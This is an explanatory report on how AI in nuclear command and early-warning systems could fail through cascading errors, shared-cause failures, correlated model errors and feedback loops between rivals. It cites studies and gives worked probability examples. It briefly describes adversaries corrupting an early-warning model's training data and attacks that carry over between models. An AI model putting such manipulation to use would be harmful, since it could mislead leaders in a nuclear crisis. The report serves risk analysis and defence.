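# How AI systems in nuclear forces could interact unpredictably or be manipulated by an adversary

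## Nuclear command and warning systems, and where AI enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and give orders to their nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that NC3 in the United States consists of more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, most of which serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War. The United States, Russia and China are all modernising their nuclear forces and seeking military advantage from AI. Some of the new equipment will contain AI, and some of the old equipment already does if AI is defined broadly.

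Using AI in nuclear command and warning systems creates two technical problems. AI systems that feed data to one another can produce outcomes nobody designed, and an adversary can attack AI in ways that do not work on older software. Both problems matter more here than in most places because a nuclear warning leaves so little time to notice that something has gone wrong.

### From launch to order in thirty minutes

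A Russian intercontinental ballistic missile would take roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study that the US State Department commissioned from the research organisation CNA. Within that time, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack (early warning) and respond.

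Infrared satellites detect the launch first, because a rocket motor burns hot enough to be seen from orbit. Their data reach command centres in near-real time, where software compares them with preset thresholds and generates an alert if the heat signature is strong enough or the trajectory is that of a ballistic missile. According to Saltini and colleagues, in the United States at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat before an alert goes out. The second is usually a ground radar. Under a principle specialists call dual phenomenology, the two kinds of sensor should rely on different physics. An infrared satellite registers heat, while a radar registers the echo of its own radio pulses, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other. Waiting for radar confirmation delays the alert, because a radar cannot detect a missile that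 is still below its horizon.

The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, a network, then merges the raw feeds and characterises the threat. Software calculates each weapon's trajectory, probable point of impact and time to target, and other tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help analysts judge whether the alert is genuine. People check the results, though Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that pre-configured software does much of the calculation because time is so short. The alert then goes to hubs such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials can look for further confirmation, for instance from radar aircraft, before they pass it up the chain of command.

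The president hears a description of the attack, confers with advisers and considers a set of options. If the president orders a launch, pre-programmed software composes an authenticated message, which travels over several redundant routes. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world reach submerged submarines. E-6B Mercury aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations.

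McDonnell and colleagues give figures for only two parts of this sequence, the 30 minutes of flight and the 5 to 15 minutes that forces need to execute an order after receiving it. That leaves 15 to 25 minutes in total for detection, confirmation, assessment, briefing and decision. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could leave far less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, however, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who used to head the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that leaders would have days or weeks in some crises. The time pressure is also greatest for a leader who expects the incoming warheads to destroy the country's own missiles on the ground. A leader who is confident that enough of the force would survive can wait to see whether the warning was real.

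### Always and never

Designers of these systems face what the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. Nuclear forces must always carry out a valid order from the leader who has authority to give it, and the weapons must never be used or detonate otherwise. Measures that serve one requirement can undermine the other. Spare transmitters and ready-made messages serve the "always", while locks, codes and the rule that a second sensor must confirm an attack serve the "never". A lock that fails shut blocks a legitimate launch. The two-sensor rule lowers the chance that leaders act on a false alarm (a warning of attack when there is none), but it takes up minutes that a legitimate order might need.

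AI errors can prevent authorised use of nuclear weapons or make unauthorised use possible. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a weapons store that uses AI to recognise the faces or fingerprints of its staff. The software could wrongly reject authorised crews, who then could not reach the weapons to carry out an order, or wrongly admit an intruder. In most fields, engineers work out which failure would do less harm and design the machine to fail that way. In nuclear forces both failures are serious, so tuning an AI system to be cautious does not by itself make it safe.

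Dual phenomenology protects against a fault in one sensor, but much less against a fault in the software that receives both streams of data. Merging those streams is among the first jobs planners want to give to AI.

### Four kinds of software

The word "AI" in this literature covers at least four sorts of program, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest type is rule-based automation, in which people write the rules in advance and the same input always gives the same output. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the United States built in the late 1950s against Soviet bombers, used the world's first computer network to correlate radar tracks and direct interceptors towards them. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile early-warning systems still rely on rule-based programs to identify launches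 and pass the information to human operators for validation. Expert systems, which apply rules to a store of specialists' knowledge, are also rule-based. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such software because they can inspect its reasoning and predict what it will do. It typically fails in situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

In machine learning, engineers give a model many examples instead of writing rules for it, and the model adjusts itself until it can sort or predict new examples. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It is especially good at recognising patterns in images and signals, but it is much harder to inspect how a deep learning model reaches an answer than how a program with written rules does.

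Several reported uses of AI near nuclear warning systems combine or filter sensor data. The best documented is Pathfinder, at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent. Mishra and Reiner report that it fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture; previously, the data sat in separate systems and NORAD could not see the whole. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections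 that analysts might miss. The last two are development projects, and neither account establishes that a warning centre uses the product. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that work was also continuing on AI cybersecurity tools to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. US federal agencies are piloting them, and Shanahan thinks wider adoption is inevitable. He considers today's models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions, but he worries that they will influence that analysis anyway. An officer might use a language model to summarise reports for a conventional purpose, and the summary might later end up in a nuclear assessment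 with no note of its source.

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools over many steps. Businesses have adopted agents quickly. Shanahan considers their eventual use in military operations and intelligence analysis highly likely, and says they would pose enormous risks to nuclear operations because their behaviour would be hard to predict or control.

### How far integration has gone

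Published accounts of AI in nuclear forces can seem to contradict one another. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures. The same month Mishra and Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, described narrow AI tools already used in NC3 in supporting roles such as monitoring, detection and predictive maintenance. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering applications across the nuclear enterprise.

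Sources disagree about where AI enters nuclear command and warning systems largely because they define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as narrow AI, and by that definition the United States has had AI in its defences against nuclear attack since the 1950s. McDonnell and colleagues use a similarly broad definition, the ability of a computer to do tasks that people associate with intelligent beings. Their examples include Signal-A, a Russian command system that switches a missile to another stored flight plan within 10 to 15 seconds of receiving the plan's number. Few people today would call that AI. Shanahan is referring to newer technologies, such as computer vision, language models and agents.

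The boundary of NC3 is defined equally loosely. Williams includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. Shanahan would class much of that list as "nuclear-adjacent" systems, where he regards integration as "all but certain". The two therefore largely agree on the facts but differ over whether to call the result nuclear. Scharre and Depp were answering a question about the Pentagon's priorities, and some work may be under way even if it is a low priority.

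US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that it saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim that no state intends direct integration, unless he means "directly" in a narrow sense. The statement also counts against a strong reading of Mishra and Reiner, who quote it, because if there was still a gap to bridge in 2025, machine learning was probably not yet widespread in the nuclear architecture itself.

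Saltini and colleagues go further than the others and think it "highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway". They cite Strategic Command's growing enthusiasm for AI, and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear weapons laboratories and officials test their models. The agreements are weak evidence, because a laboratory trying out a language model on research problems, or checking what it knows about weapons, is very different from a warning centre depending on one.

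The public evidence indicates that American early warning uses rule-based automation throughout. Machine learning is used in systems alongside early warning and, if Pathfinder counts, in systems that feed data into it. None of these accounts describes a language model or an AI agent inside the formal warning chain.

Non-nuclear military systems may turn out to matter as much as nuclear ones. The US military used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran, and the same analysts and networks would inform leaders if a conventional war began to turn nuclear. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British government, finds that non-nuclear command systems are becoming faster, more connected and more vulnerable, with a larger attack surface and greater dependence on data. Shanahan adds that leaders may not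 know AI has shaped the information they receive.

### Russia and China

McDonnell and colleagues compiled the fullest public comparison, a matrix based on open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin. It stops in 2022, before language models became a serious military interest. Its terms for likelihood follow the scale that US intelligence agencies use, in which "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "roughly even" 45 to 55 per cent.

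| Function | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Definite use of older, "classic" AI to merge data from several sensors | Almost certain use of AI modelling for strategic warning; very likely adding AI to warning radars | Roughly even chance of pursuing AI |
| Leaders' decisions | Unclear whether work on conventional decision aids will carry over | Almost certain use of AI at the National Defense Management Center | Very likely exploring AI for merging data |
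| Orders and communications | Classic AI in transmitting launch messages; very likely exploring machine learning to monitor networks | Almost certain automation of launch-order transmission | Almost certain automation of command over land-based missiles |

The evidence for these entries is weaker than the percentages suggest. For the American use of AI in tactical warning, the study cites one author's 2014 visit to a radar station on Cape Cod. The Russian entries rely heavily on press reports about the National Defense Management Center in Moscow. That building also houses the control centre for Russia's strategic nuclear forces, but McDonnell and colleagues say they have no evidence of AI in the control centre. They judge it very likely that Perimetr, a Russian system for ordering retaliation that reportedly allows some automated operation, uses classic AI to combine sensor data, but they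 leave open how the system works.

Saltini and colleagues found no credible Chinese source that describes using AI for early warning. They inferred possible interest from Chinese commentary on American budgets, the Chinese armed forces' drive to "intelligentize", and China's past complaints about its warning systems. They also noted one reason China might move faster once it chose to, which is that its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit.

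### What could go wrong

McDonnell and colleagues name five technical challenges that could raise nuclear risk. An individual AI system may perform badly. Several systems may affect one another in unexpected ways, which they call machine-machine interaction. The training data may not suit the job, because nearly all of it comes from peacetime but the systems have to work in crises and wars. An AI system may be the wrong tool for its task. And an adversary may interfere with the AI.

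Bad performance, unsuitable data and a poor match to the task are problems with one system or the decision to use it, so its owner can at least look for them there. Machine-machine interaction and adversary action can make the whole fail even when every component passes its own tests. Interaction here means one automated system acting on another's output or behaviour, and it may happen inside one country's forces or between rivals. It is most dangerous under tight coupling, where a fault in one part reaches the others before people can step in, as when one warning program's mistake becomes another's input. McDonnell and colleagues discuss adversary action only briefly, saying that AI opens routes of attack that do not exist without it. The only one they work through is tampering with training data.

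They trace all of this to three kinds of harm. The first is mission failure, in which a state tries to use a nuclear weapon and fails. The attempt shows the intended victim that its enemy is extremely hostile but weak in execution, which is a strong reason to strike before the enemy tries again. The second is accidental or unauthorised use, in which the technical or procedural barriers fail. In the third, the barriers hold and a leader decides to escalate, perhaps on false information. For example, if an adversary had corrupted the training data of an early-warning system, the system would not launch a weapon itself, but it would give a leader a reason to launch one.

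Nuclear states' assurances that a human will stay in control mainly address accidental and unauthorised use. They offer less protection against a misinformed leader's decision, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, which fairly describes those 15 to 25 minutes. McDonnell and colleagues point out that officers who distrust a correct picture will also make poor choices. They expect operators who use a reliable system for years to lose the habit of questioning it.

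AI could also reduce some of these risks. Software might spot a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its output for an attack, and Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several false alarms. Faster analysis and faster transmission of orders would give leaders more time to think. McDonnell and colleagues weighed the benefits and risks and could not say whether the net effect would be good or bad, because it depends on what each country builds and how.

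They could not observe it either, so their account consists of informed hypotheses. They drew these from earlier literature and two one-day workshops, where experts discussed hypothetical American, Russian and Chinese forces for about 2035. Saltini and colleagues say that much of NC3 is classified and that they had to infer what some of its parts do. Outsiders cannot test a warning system, and there has never been an accidental or unauthorised nuclear escalation to study. Insiders can learn more, but Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise during a real crisis. The remaining evidence comes from things that partly resemble nuclear command, such as older warning systems, automated markets and vehicles, war games, and AI models in laboratories. How well this evidence applies to nuclear command depends on design details that governments keep secret.

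## Theories of failure in connected systems

Much of the theory of how connected systems fail grew out of the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Several minor faults had coincided and misled the operators. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and concluded that the operators could not reasonably have foreseen it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies will produce such accidents from time to time, however careful people are, because of the way their parts connect.

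Later work on software, reliability and Cold War alerts explains in more detail how this could happen in nuclear forces. An error can pass from one system to the next. Systems meant to check one another can fail together for the same reason. Two rivals' forces can react to each other in a loop that neither side designed. A measure that protects against one of these failures may not protect against the others.

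### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow's argument rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* defines interactive complexity as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned and unexpected interactions between a system's components. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short summary for people who work on patient safety, says that in a complex system no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. In Perrow's theory, tight coupling comes from processes that have to finish within a certain time once they start.

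Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads and staff have weeks to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know in advance nearly all the ways water can move through it. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults can combine in ways nobody anticipated, and operators have to act before they understand what is happening, so they may make things worse. Adding safety equipment does not necessarily help, because each new part can interact with the rest. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

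Nuclear forces seem to fit the description. McDonnell and colleagues write that complex, tightly coupled systems surround nuclear weapons, and that the arrangements armed forces have built to resolve the always/never dilemma can affect one another in unintended ways. Those arrangements can therefore make accidental or unauthorised use more likely. Perrow was less worried. According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, he thought nuclear weapon systems were so complex and prone to failure that too few of the parts would work for a catastrophe to happen by accident. His view offers some reassurance about a launch caused by machinery alone, but much less about a leader who receives a false warning and gives a valid order, because the forces train to carry out valid orders.

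The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear forces at length in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He contrasted it with the work of high-reliability theorists, several of them at Berkeley, who had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power and found organisations running dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. The theorists attributed this record to how the organisations worked. Leaders put safety ahead of other goals, and paid for spare equipment and for people to check each other's work. Junior staff had the authority to act when they saw a problem and trained constantly to do so. The organisations also learned from their mistakes, including those made in simulations.

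Sagan went through American records to see which theory described nuclear forces better. He found enough close calls, even in a force with excellent safety arrangements, to side with Perrow. On the technical side, he argued that a backup system adds complexity and can hide a fault or interfere with the equipment it backs up. He also gave political reasons: commanders want readiness as well as safety, and people who expect blame for an accident have a reason not to report it, so the organisation learns less than it should.

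A false alarm that did not lead to a launch may show that the safeguards work, or it may show how near they came to failing. The close calls all ended safely, as high-reliability theory would lead one to expect, but this ambiguity makes them hard to interpret. A Hudson Institute study uses Sagan's name for the difficulty, "the catch 22 of close calls". There is also no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so supporters of both theories can explain almost any outcome after the event. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which draws heavily on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, finds both theories too limited and proposes analysing the whole system instead.

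How much the high-reliability theorists' methods can help with AI depends largely on practice. Carrier crews handle aircraft every day, and air traffic controllers keep planes miles apart, which loosens the coupling and gives them time to correct a mistake. A warning crew gets plenty of practice at rejecting false alarms but has never seen a real attack. If commanders add a machine-learning component, the crew has to learn to recognize its mistakes, and each retraining may change them. The methods could still help, but crews would need long experience with software that stays the same.

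### Errors passed along a chain

A component can work exactly as intended and still produce a disastrous result if another system gives it bad data. McDonnell and colleagues illustrate this with a bomber. One AI system models how an enemy's air defences normally behave, and a second uses that model to plan the bomber's route. If the first system malfunctions and wrongly shows a gap in the defences, the planner will route the bomber through it and the mission will fail. Testing the planner with accurate data would not reveal this failure, because the fault is in the first system.

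A similar chain could mislead a leader. In another of their examples, an AI system that monitors changes in how an adversary moves its nuclear forces gives too much weight to a routine fluctuation. Its output goes into a second system, which combines many sources to give leaders strategic warning, meaning notice of a possible attack before any missile is launched. The leader sees a raised warning level that seems to rest on many sources. An experienced analyst might have recognised from the original data that the adversary makes the same movement every spring, but would have to know that this one input had raised the level.

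McDonnell and colleagues' example of unauthorised use combines two systems that each serve the "always" requirement. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might use AI to pass launch authority to the most senior surviving official who can communicate with the forces. It might also automate the transmission of launch orders. If the succession software malfunctioned, it could give authority to the wrong person, and the transmission software could send that person's order with little time for anyone to stop it. A human would still have made the decision, as governments promise, even though that person had no right to make it.

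These are thought experiments, and McDonnell and colleagues do not claim that any country has connected its systems in this way. In the succession example, the automated succession is more speculative than the automated transmission of launch orders, which may already exist, since they rated it as almost certain in Russia when they compared the three countries.

Older software also passes errors from one system to the next, but machine learning makes them harder to notice. A model will usually return a normal-looking answer even when its input is unlike anything in its training data, while a rule-based program is more likely to stop or report an error. Information about uncertainty can also be lost between systems. If an image classifier is 60 per cent sure that a vehicle is a missile launcher but passes on only the label "launcher", the next program counts the vehicle as a launcher. After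 three or four such steps, nobody can tell from the final display how weak the original evidence was.

A chain of errors may begin in a system far removed from nuclear command. Shanahan gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme set up in 2017, whose computer-vision models seem unrelated but could amplify the effect of other information reaching nuclear decision-makers. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and he calls the number of other networks and sensors that feed into them, or could, "staggering". A safety review confined to NC3 would miss errors that originate outside it. When several models are linked, Shanahan expects that even a minor error in one could have disproportionate consequences. Automation bias would make people less likely to catch it.

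He also warns of emergent behaviour, meaning new and unpredictable outcomes from the interaction of fairly simple components. He has less evidence for this. He knows of no true self-learning AI system that any military has fielded, and says only that a demonstration of emergent behaviour "may only be a matter of time". The examples from McDonnell and colleagues do not depend on emergent behaviour, because a plain error, a connection between systems and too little time are enough to cause a failure.

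The usual defence is to interrupt the chain with a person or an independent check that can look at the original data. This takes minutes that a warning centre may not have. It can also give false comfort, because the same error may reach a leader by two routes. If an intelligence summary and a warning assessment both rely on one misread satellite image, they will match, and the leader may take this as confirmation.

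### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent systems fail together for the same reason. Dual phenomenology is meant to prevent this, since very little can fool both an infrared satellite and a radar. But even a small departure from independence greatly reduces the second sensor's value.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real warning system. Suppose two channels each give a false alarm with probability *p* = 0.001 in a given period. If they are independent, the chance that both do so is *p* × *p*, or one in a million. Now suppose that a share *b* = 0.1 of each channel's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both. The chance of a false alarm in both is then about

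*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or roughly one in 10,000. The first term is the shared cause and the second is coincidence. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of the total, and the double false alarm has become about 100 times more likely although neither channel has become any less reliable.

A leader needs to know the chance that an attack is under way given that both channels have raised the alarm. That depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the chance of an attack in any one period is one in a million and both channels always detect a real one, a million periods would contain, on average, one attack. With independent channels, there would also be about one false double alarm, so a double alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. With the shared cause, there would be about 101 false double alarms for every real one, and the chance would fall to about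 1 per cent.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of a false alarm in both channels | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 8% |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.1% |

When all the false alarms in two channels have a common cause, a double alarm is no stronger evidence of an attack than a single one. If one in ten false alarms had a common cause, the odds after a double alarm would be about a hundred to one against an attack, but a leader who assumed full independence would think them even. Better sensors would also help less than expected. If engineers cut each channel's false alarms to a tenth and the shared proportion stayed the same, double false alarms would fall to about a tenth, rather than to the hundredth expected under independence.

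The result also depends on the political situation. If leaders in a severe crisis judged the prior chance of attack to be one in a thousand, the same double alarm with the same shared cause would imply about a 91 per cent chance of attack. That inference would be correct if the prior were correct, but if an AI system for strategic warning had inflated the prior, leaders would also overestimate the chance that the alarms signalled a real attack.

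The mathematician Linn Sennott did a related calculation in the 1980s in *Overlapping False Alarms*. She treated false alarms as customers in a queue and the staff who resolve them as a single server. In her model, dual phenomenology fails when a radar false alarm arrives while the staff are still resolving one from a satellite. She assumed that a satellite false alarm takes 3.5 minutes to resolve, halfway between the reported minimum of one minute and a case that lasted six. With 50 false alarms a year from the satellites and 50 from the radars, such an overlap would happen about once in 60 years. With 100 of each, it would happen about once in 15 years, because the rate of overlap is the product of the two alarm rates and the time each satellite alarm takes to resolve.

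Sennott assumed that false alarms were independent and noted that overlaps would be more frequent if they tended to cluster. If just one of the 100 satellite false alarms each year had a cause that also set off the radars, there would be an overlap every year instead of every 15 years. Her alarm rates are example values, however, and an overlap would not be convincing evidence of an attack on its own. The two alarms might indicate missiles from different places, or a radar track might match nothing the satellite detected.

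### Whether separately built software fails separately

Sensors based on different physics can reasonably be expected to fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that this expectation is much less justified for software. They were testing N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will very rarely be wrong at once.

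For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar reflections, determined whether they came from a threat and, if so, gave the signal to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

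Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 cases would have had two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors.

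Programs from both universities contained the same mistakes. Several students, for instance, tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

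Proponents of N-version programming objected strongly enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused critics of misstating their work. Their original claim, which covered one small program, was only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the same specification, 23 language models from several companies, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs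 computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is a different circle for some triangles. Using different programming languages or models from different companies did not remove the problem. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. This average slightly overstates the benefit, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it. Voting did almost nothing against the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for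 trios. A second program therefore protects well against one poor contractor but does little against an error that most contractors would make.

These experiments tested ordinary programs, some of them written by AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of AI models themselves. It compared 71 language models in pairs on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

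Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more in their errors. Surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. A buyer who picks the two best models on the market, from different companies, may therefore get less independence than one who picks two mediocre models. Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

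The random baseline exaggerates the finding somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people answering independently would also agree on them more than a third of the time. Exam questions also differ greatly from infrared images or radar tracks, and how often two models agree when both are wrong is a different quantity from how often both are wrong. Neither this study nor the programming experiments can supply the value of *b* for a warning system, but they do make it unsafe to assume that *b* is zero just because two products have different names.

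AI could introduce shared causes of failure into a warning system, and using different kinds of sensors would not remove them. No country has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so separate developers may train their models on the same simulations. Two contractors may build on the same base model, or a single fusion program may interpret both the satellite and the radar data. An adversary could also deliberately make several models fail together, since an attack made against one model often works on another.

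The physical difference between heat and radio echoes would survive this if the two channels kept separate software and operators could still see the original signals. Designers would have to arrange that on purpose. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures, rather than relying on chance to provide diversity.

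### Feedback between rivals

Even if a country found every shared cause of failure in its own forces, it could still be in danger from the way its systems react to another country's. The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken described this problem late in the Cold War. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, he called the shift from loose to tight coupling the greatest single change in nuclear forces in 25 years. Each superpower had closely linked its warning systems to the command of its weapons, so a disturbance in one place could quickly affect the whole force.

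A conventional army survives by being loosely coupled, because it can sacrifice one part to save the rest. A nuclear force may not have that choice. A single submarine near the coast might destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership, so commanders try to handle every small threat centrally, with immediate warning and prearranged responses.

Bracken thought a single faulty part was unlikely to start a war, and that extra checks had made this much less likely than it had been 25 years earlier. He worried more about several events close together during a crisis. Headquarters would tend to assume that simultaneous events were related, and no designer could prepare for every combination. Going on alert also means relaxing some of the checks that normally limit overreaction, so the force would become more tightly coupled just as strange reports increased.

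Each side's sensors also monitored the other's forces and, increasingly, its warning systems. Bracken wrote that American and Soviet forces had in some respects "combined into a single gigantic nuclear system". A precaution by one side could look like a threat to the other, which would then take precautions of its own. Bracken's model was the summer of 1914, when Europe's armies mobilised in response to one another. The mobilisation plans worked as intended, but political leaders lost control of the result.

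Bracken's example from the nuclear age dates from April 1978, when two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the east coast of the United States. The Americans raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft, partly to show the Soviets that they had seen the submarines. Soviet sensors apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. The American reaction calmed the Soviet side, but Bracken argued that the same exchange might have gone differently in a crisis, with many such moves at once. He based this argument on the analogy with 1914 and had no nuclear case to support it.

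In *Computer War*, published in the same volume as Sennott's paper, the Soviet control theorist Boris Raushenbakh explained how two computerised forces could be unstable together even if each had faultless hardware and software. He imagined two such forces, A and B. System A responds in proportion to the danger signs it detects. One sign makes it look more closely, three bring it to intermediate readiness, five lead to non-nuclear military action and six to nuclear war. When the signs disappear, it stands down. That makes A stable on its own, and the designers of B have probably built something similar. But each system's preparations are danger signs for the other. Control theory doesn't guarantee that two stable systems will remain stable once they are connected, and they often become unstable.

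As an illustration that describes no real forces, suppose that A raises its alert by 1.2 units for every unit B raises its own, and that B raises its alert by 0.7 units for every unit A does. A disturbance of one unit that starts at B comes back as 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 units after a full round. It shrinks to 0.71 units after two rounds and about 0.17 after ten, so the alert dies out.

If B reacts a little more strongly, with 0.9 instead of 0.7, one unit comes back as 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. After ten rounds it has grown to about 2.2, and it keeps doubling about every nine rounds. The loop dies out only if the product of the two reaction strengths is below 1. A has changed nothing between the two cases, so no test of A's own equipment would reveal the difference. B still responds to each move with a smaller one, so its commanders could truthfully describe their posture as restrained.

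Each side would need to know the other's reaction strength, but each keeps it secret, so A has to rely on a model of B that may be wrong. Engineers in most fields would connect the two systems and test them together before anyone depended on them. Raushenbakh observed that rival forces first operate as a connected system when both are on duty, and that a military conflict may be their first test.

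The arithmetic omits several factors that can limit escalation. Real forces ignore small disturbances and cannot raise their alert level forever. Leaders can telephone each other or decide to accept a risk, and a reaction can be conciliatory, as the Soviet withdrawal in 1978 was. Other omitted factors can make escalation more likely. If going on alert relaxes the checks, as Bracken argued, reaction strengths rise with the alert level, and a pair of forces that is stable in peacetime may become unstable in a crisis.

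AI could change both the strength and the speed of the reactions. A detector that flags every unusual movement would make its owner react more strongly, while one that recognises harmless exercises would have the opposite effect. Automation also shortens each round. At one round a day, somebody has more than a week to notice the pattern and call a halt before ten rounds have passed. At one a minute, ten rounds take ten minutes, which is less time than most leaders would need to arrange a conversation. Automated traders reacted to one another about that quickly in the 2010 stock market crash.

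Theories of failure now have to account for more than two countries. Bracken returned to the subject in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* and described national command systems interacting as parts of a global one. An American measure against China may look like a danger sign to Russia, so stability between each pair of countries would not guarantee stability among all three. Bracken writes of how this larger system behaves, "We do not know yet what these dynamics are."

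### Why theory cannot supply a probability

None of these theories can be used on its own to estimate how likely an accidental nuclear war is, with or without AI. The false-alarm calculation needs a value for the shared proportion *b*, and raising *b* from one in a hundred to one in ten lowers the probability that a double alarm signals a real attack from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. The feedback calculation needs figures for how strongly two governments would react to each other in a crisis. Governments have not published such figures and may not know them.

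Testing cannot establish the level of reliability that nuclear forces require. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made this argument about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million periods, testers would need to observe several million periods. Multiplying the failure rates of two versions would reduce the testing needed, but only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independence for failures this rare. Knight and Leveson could run a million cases because their program was small and its inputs were random numbers, whereas testing a warning centre would require realistic crises.

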